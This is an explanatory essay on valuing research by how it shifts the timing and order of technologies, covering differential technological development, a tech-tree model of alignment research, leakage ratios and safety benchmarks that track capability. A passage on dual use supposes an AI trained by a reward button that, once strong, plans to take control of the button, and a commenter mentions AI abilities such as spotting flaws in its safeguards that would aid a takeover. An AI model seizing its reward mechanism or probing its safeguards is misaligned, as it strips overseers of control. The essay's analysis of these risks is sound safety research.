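# Judging Research by Its Effect on When, and in What Order, Transformative AI Technologies Arrive

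## What it means to value a discovery by when it arrives

One way to judge a piece of research is by the difference it makes to when, and in what order, knowledge and technologies become available, compared with a world in which nobody did the work. People usually judge research by what it finds. The idea of judging it by timing comes from philosophers who study dangerous technologies. People who work on artificial intelligence have adopted it because many of them expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and think a good outcome depends on what else exists by the time it arrives.

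The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the timing standard in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. The discovery's value is therefore the benefit of having the information sooner, which can be much smaller than the value of the information itself. He introduces the point with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that its winner could have done something important and didn't. The mathematician Olle Häggström quoted the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), warned that it would anger many of his colleagues, and defended it.

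### A proof in March instead of June

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in March, and a rival would have proved it in June. The *baseline* is what would have happened, and when, without the work in question. Here it is a proof in June. The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happens and the baseline, which in this case is that the world has the proof three months earlier. Now suppose a shipping firm can use the theorem to save £10,000 a month. If the firm starts at once, the March proof is worth £30,000 to it. The theorem may save the firm millions over the following decades, but the firm would have saved the rest even if the proof had come in June.

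If the firm's new software won't be ready until September, the March proof is worth nothing to it. Let t be the date of the proof, T the baseline date, s the date someone is ready to use the result, and b the benefit per month. The value of the earlier proof is b × (max(T, s) − max(t, s)), which is zero whenever s falls after T. Bostrom likewise argues that a slightly earlier solution can be immensely valuable, but mostly when someone uses it straight away. If its only use is in further theory, he adds, that theory must be both important and urgent.

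A reader commenting on Häggström's post gave the example of Google's early search engine, which relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about a century old. The reader argued that Google would have lost nothing if mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, but that a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. The reader doubted that anyone can say in advance which theorems can wait. Häggström answered that researchers already choose their problems under this kind of uncertainty and can't avoid doing so. That seems right, but it implies that the standard gives little guidance on work whose uses are a century away.

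Bostrom also considers what the same person could have done instead. Some medallists, he suggests, may have spent their lives on a problem whose main attraction was that it was famously hard. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, most loves to solve hard problems and to be the first to do so, according to the Quanta Magazine profile *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). The timing standard discounts being first. Bostrom softens his point in a footnote, where he says he does not mean that nobody should do pure mathematics. He claims only that, at the margin, some of the best minds might move to problems where a slightly earlier answer makes a difference, and leave the eternal questions to more capable successors.

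The successors have already arrived for one famous problem. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). If a human prodigy had proved it in 2020, the counterfactual effect would have been to bring the proof forward by about six years. Nobody in 2014 could have known that figure, but Bostrom's general expectation held up, and it now applies to most open problems of this kind. As machines improve, the date by which a problem would be solved anyway moves earlier, so any one human proof brings the solution forward by less.

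The best objection Häggström could find was that the value of mathematics may lie in the process of discovery, and that it matters that ordinary humans carry it out. He found this arbitrary. Hardly anyone except professional mathematicians can enjoy a great proof, so the argument comes close to asking taxpayers to pay for mathematicians' pleasure. A stronger version of the objection draws on a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, which opens *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, and not theorems by themselves. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, without a conventional paper in English. It brought forward the date on which people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it may have done much less to bring forward the date on which they understand why. The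 timing standard can still apply, because understanding can also come early or late, but anyone who applies it has to specify whether they mean the arrival of knowledge or of understanding.

Häggström also noticed that, oddly, two simultaneous discoveries judged by when they arrive can each be worth nothing but together be worth a lot. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced theirs. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that the groups worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing, and that without either paper the world would have waited another ten years. Removing just one paper would then not have delayed the proof at all, while removing both would have delayed it by ten years.

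Some of the strangeness goes away once we ask who is deciding what. A funder who could have cancelled both projects was deciding whether the proof would arrive ten years sooner. A single group deciding whether to start doesn't know if its rival will succeed. If it is sure it will find the proof and gives its rival even odds, its expected contribution is five years. The standard works better for making decisions beforehand, with the information available then, than for awarding credit afterwards.

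The example depends on *replaceability*, the degree to which others would soon have done the same work. Researchers also appeal to replaceability when they defend risky discoveries. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, their work gave defenders some time while sacrificing little of the public's protection through secrecy.

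### Differential technological development

Bostrom had applied the same thinking to whole technologies in *Existential Risks* (2002), twelve years before *Superintelligence*. He argued that bans are difficult because, in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, somebody will probably build any feasible technology that promises large profits, and a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating nanobot could be terminal. But he thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as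 long as possible.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg takes an extreme form of this premise from Bostrom and calls it the technology completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide, as long as research continues. If that is true, people can influence when technologies arrive and in what order, but not whether they arrive.

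Sandberg's own survey of bans shows a more mixed record than the conjecture suggests. A treaty against blinding laser weapons came into force before any army had used them in battle, but American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since the locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. The case for working on timing depends only on bans being imperfect, which they are, and still holds if they are sometimes useful.

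Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's strategy into a principle for funders and regulators. Some technologies lower the risks of others, and one can exploit this by changing their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues sort the relevant technologies as follows:

| Kind | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power |
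| Safety | Modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at the power plant |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | A vaccine against an engineered virus |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power |

Sandbrink and colleagues advise delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing the rest. Their precedent is clean energy, where governments and firms deliberately pushed one set of technologies ahead of another. They have since become more modest about the principle. A revised abstract describes it as one lens among others and no substitute for broader governance, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the principle's old name.

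This approach assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and Nielsen doubts that they often can. A missile shield that looks purely defensive may make a country readier to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, and wonders how much such judgments depend on what people fear at the time. In 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology, but few about AI.

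### Order, gradualness and distance

Someone might want a technology to arrive in fifty years rather than five for any of three reasons, which call for different actions.

One reason is *order*, meaning that something else should come first. The standard AI example is alignment research, work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Sandberg calls the implication very clear, because powerful AI that arrived before any method of making it safe would probably be disastrous. If order were the only concern, and alignment methods were equally likely to come first either way, it would not matter whether powerful AI arrived in five years or fifty. The natural response is to speed up alignment research, or to slow capabilities research (work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for) when alignment falls behind.

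Another is *gradualness*. When a technology improves in many small steps, people get warnings and can work on its dangers once they have a fair idea of what it looks like. AI codebreaking came to public notice roughly this way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, that affected no system in actual use. The announcement about cryptography that protects the internet followed in December, giving anyone paying attention four months' notice. Delay doesn't always make progress more gradual. If AI software stalls for a decade while chips keep improving, the result is an *overhang*, unused potential that allows a sudden jump once someone exploits it.

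The last is *distance from now*. More time allows more protective work of every kind, on laws and habits as well as inventions. In August 2026 a group of AI companies published a letter urging action during the "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). The signatories expected AI-driven attacks to grow in number and complexity within months, while AI was already helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up for years. Each extra month before the attacks spread allows more repairs. Distance is a less precise protection than order, but it doesn't depend on anyone correctly naming in advance the one invention that must come first.

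### When order matters most

The order in which two technologies arrive matters when one changes the other's effect on the world. For most pairs, the order makes little difference. Nobody would be noticeably worse off if the zip fastener and the ballpoint pen had arrived in the opposite order.

The order of arrival clearly matters when a discovery protects people from a danger. If the danger arrives first, people are exposed until the remedy arrives, but they need not be exposed at all if they are already using the remedy. Sandberg points out that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Three months were worth three times as much as one month to the shipping firm, but here a shift of a few weeks can be worth almost nothing, or an enormous amount if it puts the remedy ahead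 of the danger.

One technology can also protect against the dangers of another without the reverse being true. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because he thought a superintelligence would help build defences against nanobots quickly, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Nielsen replies that this is far from obvious, since a superintelligence might help the attackers more. They disagree about how superintelligence would affect the danger from nanotechnology, and labelling either technology "defensive" doesn't resolve that disagreement.

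In cryptography in 2026, the *unlock order*, the sequence in which technologies become available to developers, came out well, partly by luck. Engineers had designed post-quantum encryption to withstand quantum computers, and the switch to it was under way when AI emerged as a codebreaking tool. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought in July that there could be no better time for this, provided AI didn't defeat the new methods too. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December don't affect the official American post-quantum standards. But much of the internet still ran on the old methods, and both companies had to bring forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

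Order also matters when an early technology closes off alternatives. According to Sandberg, the first technology to arrive tends to attract investment and users, set technical standards and shape the law, so a better rival that arrives later may not be adopted. Safety features that arrive late are also hard to get adopted. Permissive action links, code locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, appeared in the 1960s. Officers resented them, installation lagged for years even after the locks became mandatory, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

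In some cases, the value of a discovery depends almost entirely on when it arrives and in what order. Making timing and order the standard for judging research in general, and AI research in particular, would have uncomfortable results. A brilliant paper that beats its rivals by a week would count for almost nothing, and sound alignment research would count as harmful if it hastened dangerous AI by more than it hastened safety. Researchers would also have to estimate, largely by guesswork, when other people would have made the same discovery, since those people often don't know either. They would need this estimate whether they treated the problem as a game of unlocking technologies in a good order, as the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner proposed in 2023, or tried to model what a year's delay is worth.

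## Defining a good technology

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), Charlie Steiner starts from the claim that no piece of research is helpful or harmful in itself. Its effect depends on how it fits with the other research that will eventually produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His game is a deliberately crude model of that research, useful mainly because it gives the word "good" a definite meaning.

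### The game

The board is a *technology tree*, a diagram in which arrows run from prerequisites to the technologies they make possible. Play starts at the left, with what people can already do, and moves right as researchers unlock new technologies. They unlock a technology faster when it has stronger links to prerequisites they already have. Some of the technologies are forms of superintelligence, marked yellow if safe and red if unsafe. Steiner asks readers to pretend that the hastiest AI researchers start building any yellow or red technology as soon as it becomes available. Humanity wins if it unlocks a yellow technology before a red one.

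The game would be trivial, Steiner remarks, if everyone wanted to win it. But the players want different things:

| Player | Colour | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure research | Blue | See as many nodes unlocked as possible |
| Profit | Green | Be the one to unlock a profitable (green) node |
| Blind haste | Red | Unlock the nearest superintelligence, safe or unsafe |
| Beneficial AI | Yellow | Unlock a safe superintelligence before an unsafe one |

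Only the yellow players are trying to win, and they find it hard to coordinate. Nobody is trying to lose, so the danger comes mostly from how the tree is laid out. A blue or green player may supply the last prerequisite of a red node simply because it was the next interesting or profitable thing to do, and a red player would be just as happy with a yellow node if it were closer.

The best strategy depends on how much of the world's research a player can do. A strong player should take the shortest path to a yellow node that doesn't pass too close to a red one. A weak player can't choose the path, so it should work out where the dominant approach to AI is heading and do research that will favour yellow nodes over red ones once the field gets there.

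Steiner adds that players can also try to change people's minds or government policy, and that publishing a result brings its authors money and prestige but lets rivals build on it. Because nobody knows the whole tree, players have to rely more on rules of thumb than on long plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, is in his words "not just a small OpenAI", because organisations are good at different things.

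### What the definition holds fixed

Steiner calls a technology good if unlocking it for free would improve the chance of winning, given the state of the game and the players' policies. He calls it bad if unlocking it for free would reduce that chance. For a technology t, this amounts to

V(t) = P(win | state + t, policies) − P(win | state, policies)

where P(win | …) is the probability of winning under the conditions after the bar. A good technology has a positive V and a bad one has a negative V.

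Suppose that each year someone has a 1% chance of unlocking a yellow node and a 2% chance of unlocking a red one. Ignoring ties, yellow comes first one time in three. If t raises those chances to 2% and 3%, yellow comes first two times in five, so V(t) is 0.40 − 0.33, or about +0.07. The technology is good even though it makes unsafe superintelligence more likely in any given year. If t instead raises the chances to 1.5% and 4%, yellow comes first only 27% of the time, and V(t) is about −0.06. When the yearly chances are constant, a technology is good exactly when it multiplies the yellow chance by more than it multiplies the red one.

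"For free" means that t appears without anyone spending money, time or talent on it. This separates the merits of the technology from the merits of the effort to get it. The "state of the game" covers what researchers have already unlocked and what resources each player has. V(t) therefore depends on when it is assessed, and its sign may be different five years later.

The condition that policies stay the same still allows players to act differently, because a policy is a rule for choosing what to do. If t opens up a lucrative line of products, the green players will pursue it because their policy is to pursue profit, and the consequences count towards V(t). An alignment researcher therefore can't work out V(t) by imagining a world in which only alignment researchers use t.

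The second term of the formula is the baseline, in which nobody gives the players t, but they may well unlock it themselves. If a rival was about to unlock it, V(t) is usually close to zero, as with the mathematician's proof in March.

The formula counts only the order of arrival. In the first numerical example, the average wait for a superintelligence of either kind fell from about 33 years to 20, but this did not count against t. Anyone who also values gradualness or a later arrival has to define winning more narrowly or add another term to the formula.

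### From a technology to a project

Researchers don't get technologies for free. They have to choose projects, which use up effort, sometimes fail, and can change how other people behave. Let q be the chance that a project delivers t. Let D be the change in the probability of winning that comes from the project's influence on other players' policies, and let O be what the same people and money would have added to that probability elsewhere. The project is then worth roughly

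q × V(t) + D − O

with V(t) worked out for the date when the project delivers, because the state of the game will have changed by then.

Suppose V(t) is +0.02 and the project has a 30% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.006. If the same team could have worked on a technology with a V of only +0.01 but an 80% chance of success, it has given up an expected value of 0.008. With D at zero, the project is worth −0.002, even though its technology is the better of the two.

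D can be positive or negative. Steiner thinks that research can do a lot of good by attracting funding and getting neutral researchers excited about safety. But one commenter on his post said that discussions of AI safety, particularly about AI that improves itself, may have inspired some people to work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work a human can. The commenter saw some truth in the claim that such discussions had hastened AGI, but wasn't convinced that they had done harm on balance.

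*When is AI safety research harmful?* describes how safety work can affect deployment. Nobody sells a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, because it would be unprofitable. If safety research removes the failures that customers notice but leaves a rarer, larger danger in place, it may bring a more dangerous product to market. This effect is already included in V(t) if the manufacturer is following its old policy, such as always selling whatever makes money. It belongs in D if the research changes that policy, for example if a reassuring paper persuades a firm to stop waiting for outside evidence of safety.

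### Three meanings of "dual use"

People often describe risky research as "dual-use", and Steiner complains that they mash several meanings together.

Outside AI alignment, a dual-use technology is one that people can use, as it is, for good or ill. For example, nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs. An engineer can establish that a technology is dual-use by studying it, without knowing who else is doing research or what they want.

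Alignment researchers often use "dual-use" to mean work that advances both alignment and capabilities. By this standard, much alignment research is dual-use, partly because the two are hard to distinguish. *Alignment and capabilities* (2023) points out that the people who write a chess program intend it to win. If alignment means doing what the programmers intend, a program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. The same piece mentions a 2018 OpenAI proposal for making AI safer through debate, which also improved image classification accuracy.

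Steiner's own meaning, which he calls "the tech tree sense", is that a technology is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. "Good" and "bad" here describe a technology's effect on the chance of winning, so the label depends on the rest of the tree and on the other players.

A technology can be good in one of these senses but not in another. For example, an AI might learn by trying to get a human to press a reward button. While the system is weak, the button gets it to do the tasks the human wants, so a better version of the scheme would look like progress on both alignment and capabilities. Once the system is strong enough, it plans to take control of the button. Measurements on today's AI would show the two benefits but not the red node that the scheme leads to. Robustness to unusual inputs is another example. One researcher might want it as a component of a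 larger alignment plan, but somebody else can use it to make AI work in new domains and never build the rest of the plan.

Steiner thinks any alignment research with direct applications will be dual-use, because a very clever AI is useless if it doesn't do what you want. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. He is partly reassured because a way of designing an AI's motives that is clever enough to make bad AI feasible can presumably be used in good AI too. But he still sees a danger, since alignment work can make large models that plan in the real world more profitable, and so bring unsafe AI closer before anyone understands how to build safe AI.

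A technology that is dual-use in the tree sense can be good or bad. In both numerical examples above, t helped bring about yellow and red nodes, but it was good in one and bad in the other. Steiner takes the label as a reason to ask whether other people would also want to use the research, and how they might use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. He worries less about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that helps unlock entirely new capabilities.

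### The leakage ratio

A much simpler way to judge research is to compare how much it adds to safety with how much it adds to general AI. Gooen and Shovelain (2015), in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, turned this comparison into a numerical test. (FAI stands for "friendly" AI, an older name for AI with values that humans would favour.) Raemon, a commenter on Steiner's post, described a similar picture, learned from the researcher Andrew Critch, with one fuel tank for capabilities and another for alignment. Many pieces of research add to both tanks, in different proportions, and if the capabilities tank fills first, everyone loses.

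Let F be the amount of safety research still needed for safe AI, and G the amount of general research still needed for unsafe AI. A project that produces f units of safety research and g units of general research has a *leakage ratio* of g/f. According to Gooen and Shovelain, the project does more good than harm only if

g/f < G/F

In the example, F is 2000 and G is 200, so the leakage ratio must be below 0.1. Put another way, the world needs ten units of safety research for every unit of general research.

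One imaginary project, a rat simulation, has a leakage ratio of 0.17, or one unit of general research for every six units of safety research. If 2000 units of safety research and 200 of general research are needed, 10 units of safety research are required for each unit of general research. Enough work on the simulation to produce 60 units of safety research and 10 of general research leaves 1940 and 190 still to do. This raises the required ratio to 10.2, so the project fails even though it produces mostly safety research. A mathematics paper with a leakage ratio of 0.09, or one unit of general research for every eleven of safety research, passes. Producing 110 units of safety research and 10 of general research this way leaves 1890 and 190, which lowers the required ratio to 9.9.

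The limit is severe for a group that hopes to finish the safety research by itself, and Gooen and Shovelain call their own numbers "a bit depressing". Suppose everyone else produces E units of general research a year and almost no safety research. The group produces f units of safety research a year and leaks a fraction L of that amount as general research. To finish in time, it needs f > 10 × (E + L × f), or f > 10E / (1 − 10L). If it leaks nothing, it must produce more than ten times as much safety research as everyone else produces general research. If L is 0.05, it must produce more than twenty times as much. If L is 0.1, no amount of work is enough.

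The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that a fixed amount of general research is enough for unsafe AI, that a fixed amount of safety research is enough for safe AI, and that whichever total people reach first determines which kind they get. The calculation for a single group also assumes that research continues at a steady pace and that the group and the outside world don't affect each other's output. The model treats its units of research as directly comparable but doesn't define them precisely. A commenter on the post called the all-or-nothing assumption the most controversial, and hopefully false. The model isn't very useful if people have a long time to work on an AGI while it develops.

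Another problem is that the test compares a project with what the world needs, while a counterfactual test compares it with what the world would do anyway. Suppose that other researchers produce 10 units of safety research and 2 of general research each year, and would finish the general research in 100 years and the safety research in 200. The rat simulations, with their 60 and 10 units, cut these times to 95 and 194 years, so the gap shrinks from 100 years to 99. Because nobody knows the true totals, narrowing the gap makes it slightly more likely that safety comes first. Yet the simulations fail the test, because their ratio of 6 to 1 falls short of the 10 to 1 that the world needs. If outside research is steady, a project helps when its ratio is better than the 5 to 1 that everyone else produces.

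A commenter called jessicat made a deeper objection, that the two tanks may not be separate. On this view, safety research aims to reduce the problem of building safe AI to a general AI problem, and most of the remaining work is solving that general problem. If someone showed how to make an AI safe using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, any advance in reinforcement learning would bring both safe and unsafe AI closer. Jessicat expected little leakage while researchers looked for such a reduction, but so much afterwards that the means to build unsafe AI would almost certainly exist before safe AI did. A strict limit of 0.1 would forbid this second stage, although nobody could reach safe AI without going through it.

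Gooen and Shovelain replied that their framework could account for this, because the research needed to find a reduction would be part of F. If that research was easy, they argued, leakage would not be much of a worry. Jessicat agreed that the framework could still work if applied separately to each stage. It can, but someone then has to work out what the stages are and what each makes possible, which amounts to drawing a technology tree.

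Steiner explained in the comments that his tree was largely a reaction to ratios of this kind. He wrote that they summarised the results of his decisions about research priorities but not the reasoning behind them. Two projects could both be given a leakage ratio of 0.09 even if one leaks many small improvements to existing products and the other leaks the last missing prerequisite of a red node. The second should have a higher ratio, but to assign it, a researcher must already know what the project will unlock.

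Ratios still have an advantage over a simple yes or no. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* (2023) argues that most practical alignment techniques both bring powerful AI somewhat closer and somewhat improve the chance of success, and that people shouldn't ignore either effect. But it also predicts that many people who join AI companies to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a ratio just good enough to let them tell their acquaintances a positive story. Ratios based on private judgement do little to prevent this.

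### Measuring safety against capability

The ratio would be harder to fudge if researchers could measure it. *My simple model for alignment vs capability* suggests taking all the results of a research agenda that were good enough to get a name and that later researchers used or applied to real systems, then comparing how many served alignment with how many served capability. This is easy for an old agenda, but it counts a minor trick as much as a breakthrough, and there are no results to count when a researcher is deciding whether to start a new agenda.

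*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) guides researchers in analysing how their work affects existential risk. One of its aims was to make systems safer than general progress alone would make them. Developers compare AI models on standard tests called benchmarks, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general progress.

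They took 26 chat models and twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found the single dimension along which the models' scores varied most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and zero means no relationship. The capability tests themselves had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. A higher score always means a safer model:

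| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
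| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and to the computing power used in training. A company could train a larger model, get higher scores on these benchmarks, and present them as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

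The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a model's Brier score can improve even if its calibration does not.

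Under the counterfactual standard, a high correlation is a reason to work on something else. If the kind of truthfulness TruthfulQA tests improves whenever developers build a more capable model, it will arrive without help from safety researchers. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so there was no reason to expect general progress to fix it. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain or emerge as models grow.

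These figures describe how scores vary between models, so none of them is a leakage ratio, which describes what one piece of research adds. A technique could make a model much more truthful without making it more capable in any other way, even though truthfulness and capability usually rise together. To measure leakage directly, a researcher would have to apply the technique to a fixed model and record how both scores change. Ren and colleagues discuss this practice but consider it a weak safeguard because later researchers have found it easy to ignore. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

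Their broader conclusion counts against the kind of reasoning Steiner recommends. They found that plausible verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and they want to replace such arguments with measurement. This is a fair warning to anyone drawing a technology tree by reasoning alone. But a correlation across existing models can't show which later technologies a method will make possible, so measurement can correct parts of the tree but can't replace it.

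Three studies from 2026 suggest that the measurements are less clear-cut. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Model rankings on this test matched rankings on reasoning tests better than rankings on other bias tests.

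Desai and colleagues also found that models which were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at avoiding unnecessary refusals. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar split. Across eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, a single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three abilities explained 77%. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to the ability underlying the TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer benchmarks. This is a problem for the leakage ratio, whose denominator requires a single unit of safety research, because a project that makes models refuse more may improve one kind of safety while reducing another.

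Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. A score that weighted safe and unsafe records equally correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge. A score that counted only how often the model recognised safe records correlated at 0.16, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between this second score and a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks also disappeared, with the correlation going from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with eighteen. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is still a small sample, so their correlations near the 40% line deserve less trust than those above 80%.

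### Which nodes are safe?

Even a perfect measure of capability would not settle which nodes are yellow. Someone asked under Steiner's post whether his model could handle disagreement about the colours. The answer was that there is no simple solution, and that people should take disagreement seriously, both as evidence and for practical reasons, but sometimes go ahead despite it.

One commenter on the post suggested that if the computers of 2023 were too weak for any AI to take over the world, then every node was arguably yellow for the time being, whatever algorithms researchers discovered. Another replied that the hardware was already well past the danger point, and that only the lack of a sufficiently advanced algorithm was preventing disaster. These two could agree on every arrow in the tree and still assign opposite values to the same algorithm.

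A third commenter suggested that all autonomous superintelligence might lead to the same outcome, however its developers tried to align it. If that outcome is human extinction, there are no yellow nodes. The probability of winning is then zero whatever anyone unlocks, so V(t) is zero for every technology and the definition can't rank them. People could then only delay losing. Steiner acknowledges a similar case, writing that if every path to a yellow node unlocked red ones much earlier, doing nothing would at least give us a few more months.

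In 2026, the debate over which technologies are good is about whether to let AI do alignment research. Some researchers want to make models better at philosophy and other subjects where answers are hard to check, so that AI can help solve alignment in time. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues against this. Poor judgement and weak conceptual reasoning hold back AI in capabilities research as well as alignment research, so fixing them would probably speed up both. That would leave less time for work that smarter AI would not speed up much, such as passing laws. Developers would also have to trust an AI before handing alignment research over to it, and current models can still be sycophantic and dishonest.

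A commenter who works on making models better at philosophy replied that skills can be more separate than the post suggests. For example, a speaker of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them much better at it in English. The commenter also argued that AI companies are pushing so hard on general capabilities that outsiders can add little. The commenter was more worried about abilities that would help an AI take over and that no company is trying to train, such as spotting flaws in the safeguards around it, because an outsider's contribution could make a real difference there.

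Experiments could settle part of this. The post's author offers to reconsider if someone shows that a narrow ability can improve without any method that would carry over to other abilities. But the two also disagree about where the path leads, which correlations between benchmarks can't settle. The commenter thinks current models are aligned well enough that making them more competent makes them more useful for alignment, and notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is much more helpful in such work than Opus 4.1 was. The post's author expects trust to remain the bottleneck, and isn't sure that handing over the research is a good idea. So the commenter sees an AI that can do philosophy as a step towards a yellow node, while the post's author thinks it may be a step towards a red one.

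Another commenter defended the philosophical work, arguing that people may be wrong about what counts as a yellow node. If there are moral truths and humanity's best guess about them is mistaken, an AI that faithfully follows that guess could be worse than extinction. Someone who believes this would mark as red some of the nodes that Steiner's yellow players are racing to unlock, and would consider much of the research leading to them harmful.

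## Mapping which technologies would arrive first by default

Steiner's definition of a good technology compares the chance of winning with and without it. To apply this definition to a project, a researcher needs some idea of the default order, the order in which technologies would arrive if the project never happened. Because nobody can map the whole tech tree, Steiner recommends in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* listing only the part that the project is likely to affect, then writing short stories about how people would use the results, as intended and otherwise.

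### Drawing part of the tree

The researcher in the earlier example wants robustness to unusual inputs as one component of a larger alignment plan. It is easiest to draw this map backwards from its two end states, a superintelligence that the full plan has made safe and one that nobody has made safe. For each, the researcher asks what its builders would need just beforehand, and repeats the question for each answer until the chain reaches things people can already do. The safe superintelligence needs robustness and the rest of the plan. The unsafe one might need agents that can work unsupervised in unfamiliar settings, and those agents need robustness too.

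An alignment researcher could easily forget the agents. Steiner suggests asking who else would want the research and what they would use it for, which helps here. Companies that sell agents would want it so they could move their products into new lines of work. Steiner finds vivid answers the most useful but offers few general rules for reaching them, because they depend on detailed beliefs about a particular technology and the people around it.

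The researcher also needs to mark who is working on each node, and raw headcounts are misleading. In 2023 Steiner estimated that there were about 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers, which makes one more person working on robustness look irrelevant. But ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning in 2022, and many of those offered quick fixes for existing products. Steiner guessed that the effective number of people, counting only work that would bring superintelligence closer, was about ten, which is a far better entry for the map than 300,000.

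The next step is to estimate a range of arrival dates for each technology. Suppose a safe technology is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2040, and a dangerous one at any time from 2034 to 2044. If the two dates are independent, the safe one comes first 82% of the time. But if both depend on the same prerequisite, and the dangerous one always takes four years longer, the safe one comes first every time, even though the ranges are unchanged. Someone who estimates each date separately and ignores shared prerequisites can therefore badly misjudge the order.

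### Early arrivals change the players

Steiner's definition holds the players' policies fixed. This is reasonable for the next few nodes but less so further along, because early technologies change who has power and what tools they have. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) illustrates this with several possible orders of arrival. In one, a breakthrough lets AI rapidly improve itself before it has changed much else, so AGI arrives in a world whose governments and companies look much like today's. It may then be best to prepare to automate safety research or to coordinate a slowdown.

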